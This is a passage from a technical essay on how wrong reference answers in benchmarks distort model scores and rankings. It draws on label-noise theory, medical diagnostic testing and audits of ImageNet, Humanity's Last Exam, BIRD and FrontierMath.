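| 0% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| 10% | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| 25% | 72.5% | 70% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 41% | 42% | −1 point |

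If each question has two options and a fraction $e$ of the key is wrong, independently of the models' errors, every difference between models' scores is multiplied by $1 - 2e$. The ranking therefore stays the same as long as less than half of the key is wrong. With more options, the ranking tolerates more errors in the key, because a model's wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong answer in the key. With four options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three, the factor is $1 - \tfrac{4}{3}e$, and the ranking stays the same until three quarters of the key is wrong.

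In the two-option formula, swapping the model's accuracy with the key's doesn't change the score. A 95% accurate model scores 86% against a 90% accurate key, and so does a 90% accurate model against a 95% accurate key.

The score alone measures the model's agreement with the reference answers, so it can't show which of the two is more accurate. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) uses an equation of the same form to show that, when a model's error rate is fixed below one half, its disagreement with the labels grows as the labels get worse.

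### When the model and the key make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption because people and models often find the same items hard. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of items, and a 90% accurate model gives the key's wrong answer on each of them and the right answer on the rest. Then $t = 0$ and $u = 1$, and the model scores 100%. The 95% accurate model with independent errors scores 86% against the same key. Its true lead of 5 points becomes a deficit of 14, which is a swing of 19 points out of a possible 20.

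A model is especially likely to share errors with the reference answers when it has learned from labels produced by the same process. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the errors in widely used test sets were mostly systematic. A labeler is more likely to mistake a tiger for a cheetah than for a CD player, and a model can learn to do the same. On mislabeled images, larger classifiers matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, though this did not change the ranking over the full test sets. Northcutt and colleagues leave open whether this happened because larger models fit the labelers' habits more closely or because researchers had chosen model designs by their scores on the faulty labels.

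A very high score can be evidence of shared errors. If 10% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%. A model that scores 95% must therefore give the same wrong answer as the reference on at least half of the questions where the reference is wrong.

### An imperfect reference test in medicine

Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older one that is itself imperfect. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of ill people for whom it is positive, which machine learning researchers call recall. Its *specificity* is the share of healthy people for whom it is negative. The *apparent* sensitivity is what researchers get if they treat the reference test's verdicts as the truth. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a formula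 for it in numbers of patients. In proportions, it is

$$\text{apparent } Se = \frac{P \cdot Se_R \cdot Se + (1-P)(1-Sp_R)(1-Sp)}{P \cdot Se_R + (1-P)(1-Sp_R)}$$

where $P$ is the share of patients who are ill, $Se$ and $Sp$ are the new test's true sensitivity and specificity, and $Se_R$ and $Sp_R$ are those of the reference. The formula assumes *conditional independence*: among ill patients, and separately among healthy ones, the two tests make their mistakes independently.

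Suppose 2,000 of 20,000 patients are ill. The new test has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and the reference has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The reference is positive for 1,800 of the ill patients and 900 of the 18,000 healthy ones, or 2,700 in all. The new test is positive for 1,710 of those 1,800 (95%) and 45 of those 900 (5%). Its apparent sensitivity is therefore 1,755 out of 2,700, or 65%.

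This does not contradict the limit of $e$. The reference is wrong for 5.5% of patients, and the new test's overall accuracy falls by about 5 points, from 95% to 90%. But sensitivity is calculated only over the patients marked ill in the reference, and a third of those are healthy. If half of the 20,000 patients had been ill, the apparent sensitivity would have been 90%. A model's measured recall on a rare category is likely to be distorted in the same way when the answer key is imperfect.

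Researchers can run the formula backwards to recover the true values only if they know how accurate the reference is. Sherwin does this twice with the same patient counts. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the new test's corrected sensitivity and specificity are 91% and 86%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, the corrected values are 85% and 100%.

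The correction also fails when the two tests share errors. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated tests with independent and correlated errors. The standard correction worked well when errors were independent, although it could produce impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when the disease was very rare or very common. It gave wrong answers when errors were correlated. They also reanalyzed data on a cell test for precancerous changes, which earlier researchers had compared with biopsies. The correction raised the test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%, but the higher figure depends on the assumption that the cell test and the biopsy miss different patients.

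A test can look better than it is when its errors are correlated with the reference's. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* includes a constructed example in which the reference finds half of the ill patients and never calls a healthy patient ill. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% has a measured sensitivity of 80% if its errors are independent of the reference's, but 96% if the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among ill patients.

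### Measures that keep models in the right order

Even with independent errors, apparent sensitivity can rank two tests in the wrong order. Suppose a cheaper test has a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 80%, both worse than those of the new test above. Against the same reference, with 10% of patients ill, the cheaper test has an apparent sensitivity of 69% and the new test has 65%. This happens because the reference labels 900 healthy patients as ill, and the cheaper test's many false alarms among them count as correct detections.

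The cheaper test does much worse on apparent specificity, 79% against 94%, and averaging the two error rates restores the order. The average is the *balanced error*, which counts mistakes on both classes equally however common each class is. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that this works in general for a certain kind of label noise. Let $\alpha$ be the share of items labeled positive that are really negative, and $\beta$ the share labeled negative that are really positive. For any classifier,

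$$\text{measured balanced error} = (1-\alpha-\beta) \times \text{true balanced error} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

As long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1, the differences between scores shrink but the ranking stays the same. In the medical example, $\alpha$ is one third and $\beta$ is about 0.01. The better test's balanced error rises from 5% to 20.5%, and the cheaper test's from 13.5% to 26.1%. The AUC, which developers quoted for most of the hospital's imaging tools, follows the same formula.

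Plain accuracy has no such protection when the key is wrong more often about one class than the other. Suppose 500 fields are wheat and 500 are barley, and the key's only errors are 200 wheat fields listed as barley. Model X correctly identifies 95% of the wheat and 80% of the barley, and model Y correctly identifies 80% of the wheat and 90% of the barley. Both models are as accurate on the mislabeled wheat as on the rest of the wheat.

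| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Measured balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 87.5% | 69.5% | 76.8% |
| Model Y | 85.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |

X is better, but Y scores higher on plain accuracy because it calls more wheat fields barley, as the key does. X ranks first again on balanced accuracy, which is one minus the balanced error. Menon and colleagues show that, among weighted sums of the two error rates, only balanced error and its multiples shrink in this regular way at every level of noise. Plain accuracy is safe when the key is equally likely to mislabel either class.

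The formula comes from work on training models with faulty labels, but it applies equally to scoring finished ones. It requires that the chance of a wrong label depend only on the item's true class. An answer key that is wrong mainly about young wheat, which might look more like barley, breaks that condition if the models also struggle with young wheat. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends part of the theory to noise that varies from item to item. It shows that, under certain conditions, aiming for the highest AUC on noisy labels still leads towards the best possible ranking of the items. This does not guarantee that any two imperfect models will keep their order. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026), which estimates the best achievable values of both measures, still lists arbitrary item-dependent noise as a limitation.

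### Why more items do not fix a bad key

Scores also vary with which items a test happens to include. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of this *sampling error* on leaderboards, where the top model is likely to be partly lucky. In the paper's snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two models tied for first with 79.2%, and the paper estimates that luck accounted for 0.9 points of that score. For comparison, the top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. This kind of luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a test with four times as many tasks would roughly halve it.

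Xu and colleagues estimate the effect of luck on scores by repeatedly drawing tasks from the test, along with the marks models received on them. This method uses the marks as they are, so it cannot detect wrong ones. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) formally distinguishes two gaps. The first is between accuracy on a finite noisy sample and accuracy on an unlimited supply of equally noisy items. The second is between accuracy on that unlimited supply and accuracy on correct labels, and collecting more items closes only the first.

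Adding items to a test can make a wrong ranking more likely. Suppose two models give different answers on 10% of two-option items, where only X is right on 6% of all items and only Y on 4%. If the answer key is wrong on a quarter of the items where only X is right, X alone gets credit on 4.5% of all items and Y alone on 5.5%. Y then scores higher about 74% of the time on a random test of 500 items, and about 99% of the time on a test of 5,000.

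New test items help only if their reference answers have different faults. *SALUS* compares the top 30 systems on BIRD's development set with their official ranking on a hidden test set. Pairs of systems too close to separate on the first set kept their order on the second far more often than chance would predict. *SALUS* takes this as a sign that the hidden set may have similar faults, but the evidence is weak because a small real difference between two systems would also tend to show up in both sets. The stable rankings on the rebuilt ImageNet test may also reflect shared faults, since crowd workers supplied the labels for both versions.

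### One label for many items, or several labels for few

An evaluator with money for 3,000 labels could buy one label each for 3,000 items, or three each for 1,000 items and take a majority vote. Voting makes the reference answers more accurate but leaves fewer items to test on. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that single labels are better for finding the more accurate of two classifiers on two-option questions, if the budget is large enough and certain assumptions hold.

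If each label is right with probability $q$ and the better classifier's true lead is $\epsilon$, the expected measured lead is $(2q-1)\epsilon$. This is the factor $1-2e$ again, with $q = 1-e$. Voting among three raters multiplies the expected lead by

$$1 + 2q(1-q),$$

which is never more than 1.5. Tripling the number of items reduces sampling error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73, which is worth more. Say the raters are right 80% of the time, so that a vote of three is right 89.6% of the time. If one model truly leads by 2 points and the two models differ on 20% of items, it comes out ahead about 93% of the time with 3,000 single labels and about 86% of the time with 1,000 majority labels.

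The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets, but a numerical search over more than four billion combinations of values found no exception at small ones. The result depends more heavily on its assumptions about the labels:

- For every item, a randomly chosen rater is more likely to be right than wrong. Dorner and Hardt take the correct answer to be whatever a majority of the whole population of raters would say, so a mistake that most raters share does not count as an error at all.
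- When only the better model is right, the labels must be at least as accurate as when only the worse model is right. A worse model that had trained on part of the test set, for instance, could have learned its wrong labels and broken this condition. More single labels might then favor the wrong model, while voting could rescue the order.
- Voting must not clean up the labels much more where that helps the better model.
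- Unlabeled items must be cheap. If each item is a new brain scan, a second opinion on an existing scan may cost far less than another patient.

Dorner and Hardt still recommend collecting several labels for a small sample at the start, to check whether raters understand the question and whether their mistakes look random. They leave open the cases of questions with more than two options and of schemes that add a third label only when the first two disagree.

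Single labels also give a poor estimate of a model's accuracy. If raters are right 80% of the time and err independently of the model, a model that is 95% accurate would score 77%. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model is accurate enough to use needs more accurate labels, or a reliable estimate of how often the labels are wrong.

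## What happened when answer keys were corrected

Several teams have corrected the answer keys of well-known benchmarks and scored the same models again. Some scores rose by more than ten points. On ImageNet and Humanity's Last Exam, the models stayed in almost the same order, but on a sample of BIRD, the database benchmark, many changed rank. This difference depends partly on how many answers in the key were wrong, and partly on whether some models had been making the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

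### Ten datasets in 2021

Northcutt and colleagues made the first systematic audit of test labels across many datasets, covering ten widely used ones of images, text and sound. Rechecking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used classifiers to choose which labels to check. For each item, a classifier that had not trained on it gave a probability for every possible label. A method called *confident learning* used these probabilities to estimate how often labelers had confused each pair of classes, and therefore how many labels were wrong. It then flagged that number of items, starting with those where another label's probability most exceeded that of the given label.

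Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged item and chose the original label, the suggested one, both or neither. For the two largest datasets, they saw only a random sample of the flagged items. Northcutt and colleagues counted the original label as an error unless at least three of the five workers chose it. The workers confirmed about half of the flags. Label error rates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches, and averaged 3.3%.

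For ImageNet the rate was 6%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. In 1,428 of these, most workers agreed that the suggested label was the right one. In the rest, the original and suggested labels both fitted, neither did, or the workers could not agree.

These rates are minimums, because nobody had looked at the items that the method did not flag. Northcutt and colleagues therefore asked experts to review about 1,900 ImageNet images, with one random flagged and one random unflagged image from each class where possible. The experts spent 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 for the crowd workers, and found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so these problems add about 14 percentage points to the estimate for ImageNet, bringing it to roughly 20%.

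That figure includes images whose original label was incomplete rather than false. In more than half of the unflagged images with a problem, the experts thought both labels applied. The total would be nearer 10% if it included only images whose original label the reviewers rejected outright.

Correcting the labels barely changed how classifiers ranked on the full test, because the 1,428 correctable images were only 2.9% of it. On those images alone, however, the ranking of 34 ImageNet classifiers nearly reversed. NASNet, a large classifier, fell from 1st with the original labels to 29th with the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from 34th to 1st.

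To see how many label errors it would take to change the models' ranking, the researchers kept every image whose wrong label could be corrected and randomly removed correctly labeled ones. With corrected labels, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the originally mislabeled images made up about 9% of those remaining. With the original labels, larger models still tended to score higher, so someone with data that noisy could easily choose the worse model.

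Part of the reversal might come from how the images were selected. The ImageNet flags relied on a ResNet-50, and an image counted as correctable only if workers accepted the label suggested from its predictions. This might favor ResNet models because they resemble that classifier, and ResNet-50 did come 2nd with the corrected labels. But ResNet-18 came ahead of it. Among classifiers for CIFAR-10, the smaller VGG-11 also beat the larger VGG-19. Similarity to the classifier used for selection does not easily explain why the smaller model in each family did better.

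### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, designed so that the leading models of the time would fail. Keeping only questions that models fail also tends to keep questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and the models get 80% of the other 950 right. The filter keeps the 190 they get wrong and nearly all of the 50 faulty questions, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. About 21% of the questions in the finished test then have a wrong reference answer, compared with 5% of those submitted.

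In an early audit, the research organization FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-searching AI agent and outside experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the reference answers and supported about 50%, while the verdict on the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the benchmark's original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

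*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and AI models made eight attempts at the answer. Internal reviewers used this evidence to pass 668 items unchanged. For items that looked fixable, two teams of experts each proposed a repair, models suggested others, and internal experts chose the final version. This produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the team lacked the right specialists.

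It would be a mistake to conclude that 1,832 reference answers were wrong. The reviewers passed an item only if they had positive evidence that it was sound, and many revisions affected only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The scores give a better idea of how many changes mattered. Most models gained about 26% as many points on the full test as on the items with a revised question or answer, so those items probably make up about a quarter of the test. (The scores cover text-only questions.)

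| Model | Full test, original | Full test, revised | Revised items, original | Revised items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
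| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

All seven models gained between 7.8 and 11.5 points on the full test. Their order stayed the same, except that Claude Opus 4.5 moved 0.6 points ahead of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with which it had been tied. That lead is doubtful, because the paper's text gives slightly different gains that would put Qwen ahead instead. Some gaps narrowed considerably, such as Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2, which fell from 7.1 points to 4.9. On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third to first.

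Zhai and colleagues rewrote questions as well as answers, and a clearer question may be easier, so the gains do not come only from a better answer key. On items where the original question was faulty, the models' average stated confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the repair, which suggests that the new wording helped.

Some revisions also settled what a question meant. One question was about *speculative decoding*, in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked what share of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because the hardware may calculate the two steps slightly differently. The revised answer is all of it, because in theory the two models are identical. Each answer is reasonable under one reading of the question, but a model that gave the original answer would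 be marked wrong under the new key.

### BIRD

Systems answer BIRD's questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The evaluator runs the system's query and the reference query on the same database and marks the system's query correct if the results match. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited 498 BIRD items with an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. The agent ran test queries and wrote a report on each item. Human experts then checked every problem it reported and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere.

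They found errors in 263 items (53%). In a newer benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow, they found errors in 76 of the 121 items with public reference queries (63%). Some mistakes were obvious. One reference query gave a location's latitude where the database expected its longitude. Another counted pupils in grades 1 to 12 using a column that also included kindergarten.

To see how errors affected the ranking, Jin and Zhu randomly drew 100 of the 1,534 items in BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the reference query in 41, the question in 19 and the accompanying background information in 17. Some items needed more than one change. For six items, they also added or changed data so that a wrong query would no longer return the right result by accident. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions of the sample.

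Twelve systems scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. The average system moved five places, and some moved nine.

| System | Place with the original items | Place with the corrected items |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1st | 7th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2nd | 11th |
| GSR | 4th | 13th |
| GenaSQL | 6th | Joint 1st |
| CHESS | 7th | Joint 1st |
| MAC-SQL | 14th | 5th |

The Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The old ranking on these 100 items correlated at 0.85 with the old ranking on the full development set, so the sample seems fairly representative.

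Still, the test has only 100 items, so each is worth a whole point, and the systems in sixth and seventh place were only two points apart. Both rankings come from the same 100 items, so chance in drawing the sample cannot explain why they differ. But the difference could be larger or smaller on the full development set.

The correlation is also imprecise. If we treat the 16 systems as a sample from a larger group of similar ones, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so the two rankings could be unrelated or fairly similar.

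The systems' answers may also have varied between runs. CHESS gained 26 of the corrected items and lost 4, for a net gain of 22, but its score rose by only 19 points, from 62% to 81%. It must have lost three points on items whose reference answers hadn't changed, perhaps because it wrote different queries the second time.

### Why the BIRD ranking changed more

A model's lead is certain to survive correction only if it is more than twice the share of faulty items, or about 52 points for Humanity's Last Exam and 96 for the BIRD sample. Neither ranking had leads close to that large, so the errors could have reordered the models in both. The share of faulty items alone is not enough to determine whether they did.

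One mistake in BIRD shows how correcting a few items can raise one system's score and lower another's. Suppose a hospital database has one row for each visit, and the question asks how many patients came in. Counting the rows gives the number of visits. The query needs the keyword DISTINCT to count each patient once, and BIRD's annotators sometimes left it out.

CHESS lost marks on five items because the reference queries lacked the DISTINCT keyword. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, made the same mistake as the annotators on two of those items and got the marks. When Jin and Zhu corrected those two queries, CHESS gained two points and SFT CodeS-15B lost two. The gap between them changed by four points, the largest change that two items out of 100 can produce.

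The revisions to Humanity's Last Exam raised all seven models' scores by similar amounts, between 30 and 40 points on the revised items. On the 48 corrected BIRD items, the overall changes for CHESS and SFT CodeS-15B are equivalent to a gain of about 40 points and a loss of about 8. This comparison is rough because the questions changed too and CHESS's total includes changes on other items. But the spread on BIRD is nearly five times as wide as on Humanity's Last Exam, and a ranking can change only when models' scores change by different amounts.

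The errors in Humanity's Last Exam may have affected models so evenly because of how people chose its questions. A filter tended to remove questions that models appeared to answer correctly. It would therefore let wrong reference answers through, but remove many that models also gave. BIRD's annotators, by contrast, made mistakes that come naturally when writing SQL, and some systems make the same ones. The models in the Humanity's Last Exam table were also fewer and their scores further apart, so it would have taken larger changes to reorder them.

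Shared errors do not explain all the score changes on BIRD. SFT CodeS-15B lost credit for 13 of the corrected items and gained it for 9, so its score fell from 56% to 52%. The missing DISTINCT explains only two of the losses. In ten others, Jin and Zhu had changed the reference query together with the question or background information. In some of these, the system may have originally made the same mistake as the annotators, but it may also have done worse with the new wording.

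To test how much the other changes mattered, Jin and Zhu had people correct only the reference queries. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking on the fully corrected items. Changes to the questions and other material therefore also affected the ranking, so the low correlation of 0.32 does not measure the effect of a bad key alone. When the AI agent corrected only the queries, the correlation was 0.73. Jin and Zhu think this is because people wrote queries for the questions as written, including their faults, while the agent wrote queries for what it took the questions to mean.

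### FrontierMath and BIRD's hidden test

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. According to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and promised new scores after a full human review.

The corrected version followed on June 12. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338. Together, the 147 corrected or removed problems make up 42% of the original 350, the same share that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives for problems with errors.

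Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a secondhand summary, reports that scores went up and the rankings stayed broadly similar. If that is right, the FrontierMath results resemble those for Humanity's Last Exam more than those for BIRD. That would make sense, because two independent attempts at a hard calculation seldom reach the same wrong answer.

BIRD's maintainers have also corrected it, but many errors remain. *SALUS* describes a manual check of 200 random items from the development set, which found errors in 68. The maintainers released an updated version in November 2025 after their own expert review, but it still contained 47 of those 68 errors.

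As mentioned earlier, BIRD's hidden test set may have similar faults, because systems rank more alike on the two sets than *SALUS* would lead one to expect from a clean hidden key. About 83% of the pairs among the top 30 systems come in the same order on both sets, compared with an expected 70%. (These percentages are conversions of Kendall rank correlations of 0.664 and 0.41.)

But the expected figure may be too low, because the calculation assumes that correcting any faulty item could move the gap between two systems by two marks, the most possible. Many corrections would move it by less, or not at all if both systems gave the same answer. *SALUS* lists an overestimate of this uncertainty as another explanation. Shared faults are plausible, especially if the same process produced both sets, but checking a sample of the hidden answers would provide far better evidence.

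### Who chooses which answers to check

Checking answers where a strong model disagrees with the key is an efficient way to find errors. But it can favor that model, because it misses the errors that the model shares with the key.

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, and 100 of them have wrong reference answers. Models M and N each answer 800 of the other 900 correctly. On the 100 faulty items, each model gives the right answer to 60, the key's wrong answer to 30 and a different wrong answer to 10. Both score 830 with the faulty key and would score 860 with a corrected one.

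An auditor now checks every item that M appeared to get wrong and corrects 70 faulty ones. The audit misses the other 30 faulty items because M's wrong answer matched the key. Suppose N answered those 30 correctly. Then only 30 of N's 60 right answers to faulty items are among the 70 corrected ones.

| | Original key | After the partial audit | Perfect key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model M | 830 | 890 | 860 |
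| Model N | 830 | 830 | 860 |

M now leads by six percentage points, although the models are equally accurate. M keeps the 30 marks it gained from mistakes it shares with the key, and it also receives the 60 it had wrongly lost under the old key. Every correction was right, but the comparison between the models is less fair with the new key.

*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) corrects 106 of the 1,082 items in a test of questions about long documents. In one, Amazon's allowance for returned goods had fallen from 156 to 62, but the reference answer gave the change as 60.3%, without the minus sign. Zhang found the errors by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but got no marks for, and acknowledges that this sample is biased and that the error rate for the whole test remains unknown. In about 95 other cases, a capable system disagreed with the reference answer, but Zhang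 could not prove the answer wrong and kept it. This limits how far the system could influence the new answers.

Jin and Zhu drew their 100 items at random, so the selection did not depend on which items a ranked system got wrong. However, their correction procedure accepts an item without human review if the AI agent finds no problem. When the agent found one, they revised the item for up to three rounds to try to reach agreement with the agent. In the larger BIRD audit, the agent missed 23 of 161 errors that human experts at the company Arcwise had found. The sample of 100 may therefore contain more than 48 faulty items, and the remaining errors are likely to be ones that o3 has difficulty detecting.

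Using several models reduces this problem but does not remove it. *SALUS* compares the reference queries with those of four leading models. On a set of BIRD items with known errors, it caught all 14 ambiguous questions but only 4 of 7 cases in which the database contained contradictory data. All four models used the same faulty data, so they could agree with the reference query and with each other. The numbers are small, but they fit the expectation that models will miss mistakes they also make.

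Zhai and colleagues were better protected against missing errors because outside experts looked at every item. They say they did not treat agreement between models as proof that an answer was correct. But models suggested repairs, and an expert who sees a fluent, plausible solution may find it harder to think of a different one. A misconception shared by several models could end up in the new key, raise their scores, and look like a successful correction.

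Zhai and colleagues also have a possible conflict of interest, because they work at Alibaba, which makes two of the eight models they tested. The published scores show no clear sign of favoritism. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points in the table, less than the average of about 9 for the seven models listed there. The text gives a higher figure for its gain, but that is also close to average. The table leaves out Alibaba's other Qwen model. The team has released its revisions, so others can check them. FrontierMath raises a similar concern, because OpenAI supports the project and competes on the benchmark. In both cases, reviewers with no stake in the ranking could settle the disputed answers without knowing which models gave them.

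### What a random sample would add

Checking a random sample of items gives an estimated error rate for the whole test that does not depend on which items a model flagged. Reviewers in *SALUS* found 68 errors in 200 random items, for an estimated error rate of 34%, plus or minus about 7 points. Checking only the items flagged by one model could not have given that estimate, because the number of errors among the remaining items would be unknown.

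A random sample can also show how well an automated check works. The system in *SALUS* flagged 37.2% of the items in the November 2025 version of BIRD's development set. On the 200 items that people had checked, it caught 86% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound items. If $r$ is the true error rate,

$$0.372 = 0.86\,r + 0.09\,(1-r),$$

which gives an $r$ of about 37%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 43%. The estimate is close to the raw figure only because the missed errors and the false alarms happened to cancel out. Northcutt and colleagues got a similar benefit from reviewing unflagged images. Without that review, their estimate for ImageNet would have stayed at 6%.

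Without a random sample, two separate audits can give a rough idea of how many errors both missed. In the 498 BIRD items, Arcwise's experts found 161 errors, and the AI agent found 228, including 138 of the experts' 161, or 86%. If the agent also found 86% of the errors the experts missed, the total would be about 266, close to the 263 that Jin and Zhu eventually counted. But both audits probably caught the errors that were easier to see, so the true number may well be higher.

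To study rankings, reviewers would also need to record how each model answered the sampled items, so they could see whether some models repeat the key's mistakes more than others. A sample of 200 might reveal a large difference, but it would not reliably separate two models a point or two apart. When two models are that close, it is more efficient to check the items on which their answers differ, whichever model the key favors.

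Two audits of random samples from BIRD found different error rates, probably because they applied different standards for what counts as an error. Jin and Zhu corrected 48% of their items, while the reviewers in *SALUS* found errors in 34% of theirs. The samples came from slightly different versions of the same development set, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. *SALUS* cites other audits of BIRD with rates from 7% to more than 50%, and attributes the differences to their methods and definitions.

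## When competent people disagree about the right answer

Experts can correct an answer key only if each question has a right answer. On many tests, careful and competent raters give different answers to the same question, and the key includes only one of those answers. Whether that makes the key wrong depends on why the raters disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

The simplest cause of disagreement is carelessness. A rater clicks the wrong button, or skims a comment and misses the insult in it. Careless raters often contradict themselves when they see the same item again, so evaluators can repeat some items to estimate how common these mistakes are.

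Raters may also disagree because the question is underspecified. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* separates *ambiguous* tasks, which give too little context to work out what the speaker meant, from *vague* ones, which rely on a poorly defined concept such as "stereotype". In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) encountered vagueness when asking people to find the first error in physics solutions written by language models. In their pilot, raters disagreed most about solutions in which the model tried an approach and then abandoned it. The researchers resolved this with a rule that trying an approach that fails is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

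Differing conventions cause disagreement even in exact subjects. One physics question in Humanity's Last Exam uses Basquin's law, which relates the size of a repeated stress to the number of cycles a material survives. Answering it requires assuming a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but Yeadon and colleagues point out that one million is an equally standard choice. If the exponent in the law were 0.1, choosing the lower limit would raise the stress the material can bear by about 26%. A model that chose one million would follow normal practice and still get no marks. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question from their study. Among the 99 questions they reviewed closely, they also found 16 whose reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible, rather than based on a different convention.

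Finally, people may have different values. Two moderators can agree on who told a joke, to whom, and how it was received, and still disagree about whether a forum should allow it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which giving raters a definition of hate speech did little to make them agree.

Disagreement is clearly an error only when a rater was careless. A rater who assumes one million cycles has correctly answered a reasonable version of the question, and adding the limit to the question would end the disagreement. A stricter instruction might also get the two moderators to give the same label, but only because whoever wrote it had taken a side. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, warn that the usual remedy, refining the instructions for the whole task, may not work if the instructions aren't the problem, for example when one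 item lacks context.

### What a majority vote hides

A key based on majority vote looks the same whether five raters split 5–0 or 3–2. Suppose 60% of a population would call a comment toxic and 40% would not. An evaluator asks five people at random and records the majority's answer. The key will list the comment as "not toxic" if at most two of the five call it toxic, which has a probability of

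$$0.4^5 + 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^4 + 10 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4^3 \approx 0.32.$$

If 60% of a population would label a comment one way and 40% the other, most members of a randomly chosen panel of five will choose the minority label about 32% of the time, even if every rater is careful. Two evaluators who each recruited their own panel would get opposite reference answers for about 43% of such comments. The chance that a panel chooses the minority label falls to 15% with 25 raters and 2% with 101. A larger panel makes the answer more repeatable, but 40% of the population still disagrees with it.

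A majority vote also hides how often people would disagree with even the best possible model. Let $p_{ik}$ be the share of raters who would give label $k$ to item $i$. A model that answers $a_i$ matches a randomly chosen rater with probability $p_{i a_i}$, so its average accuracy against such raters cannot exceed

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_k\, p_{ik},$$

the average share of the most popular label. If raters are unanimous on 60 items out of 100 and split 60–40 on the other 40, the ceiling is 84%. A model that always gives the more popular label scores 100% against the majority key, and a random rater would still disagree with it on 16% of items.

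Scoring against a randomly chosen rater instead of the majority label can reverse a ranking. On the same 100 items, suppose model X gives the minority label on 10 of the split items and matches the majority on the rest, while model Y disagrees with the raters on 6 of the unanimous items and matches the majority everywhere else. Y leads by 94% to 90% against the majority label, but X leads by 82% to 78% against a randomly chosen rater, because 40% of raters agree with each of X's minority answers and none agree with Y's 6 wrong answers.

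### Disagreement that more raters do not remove

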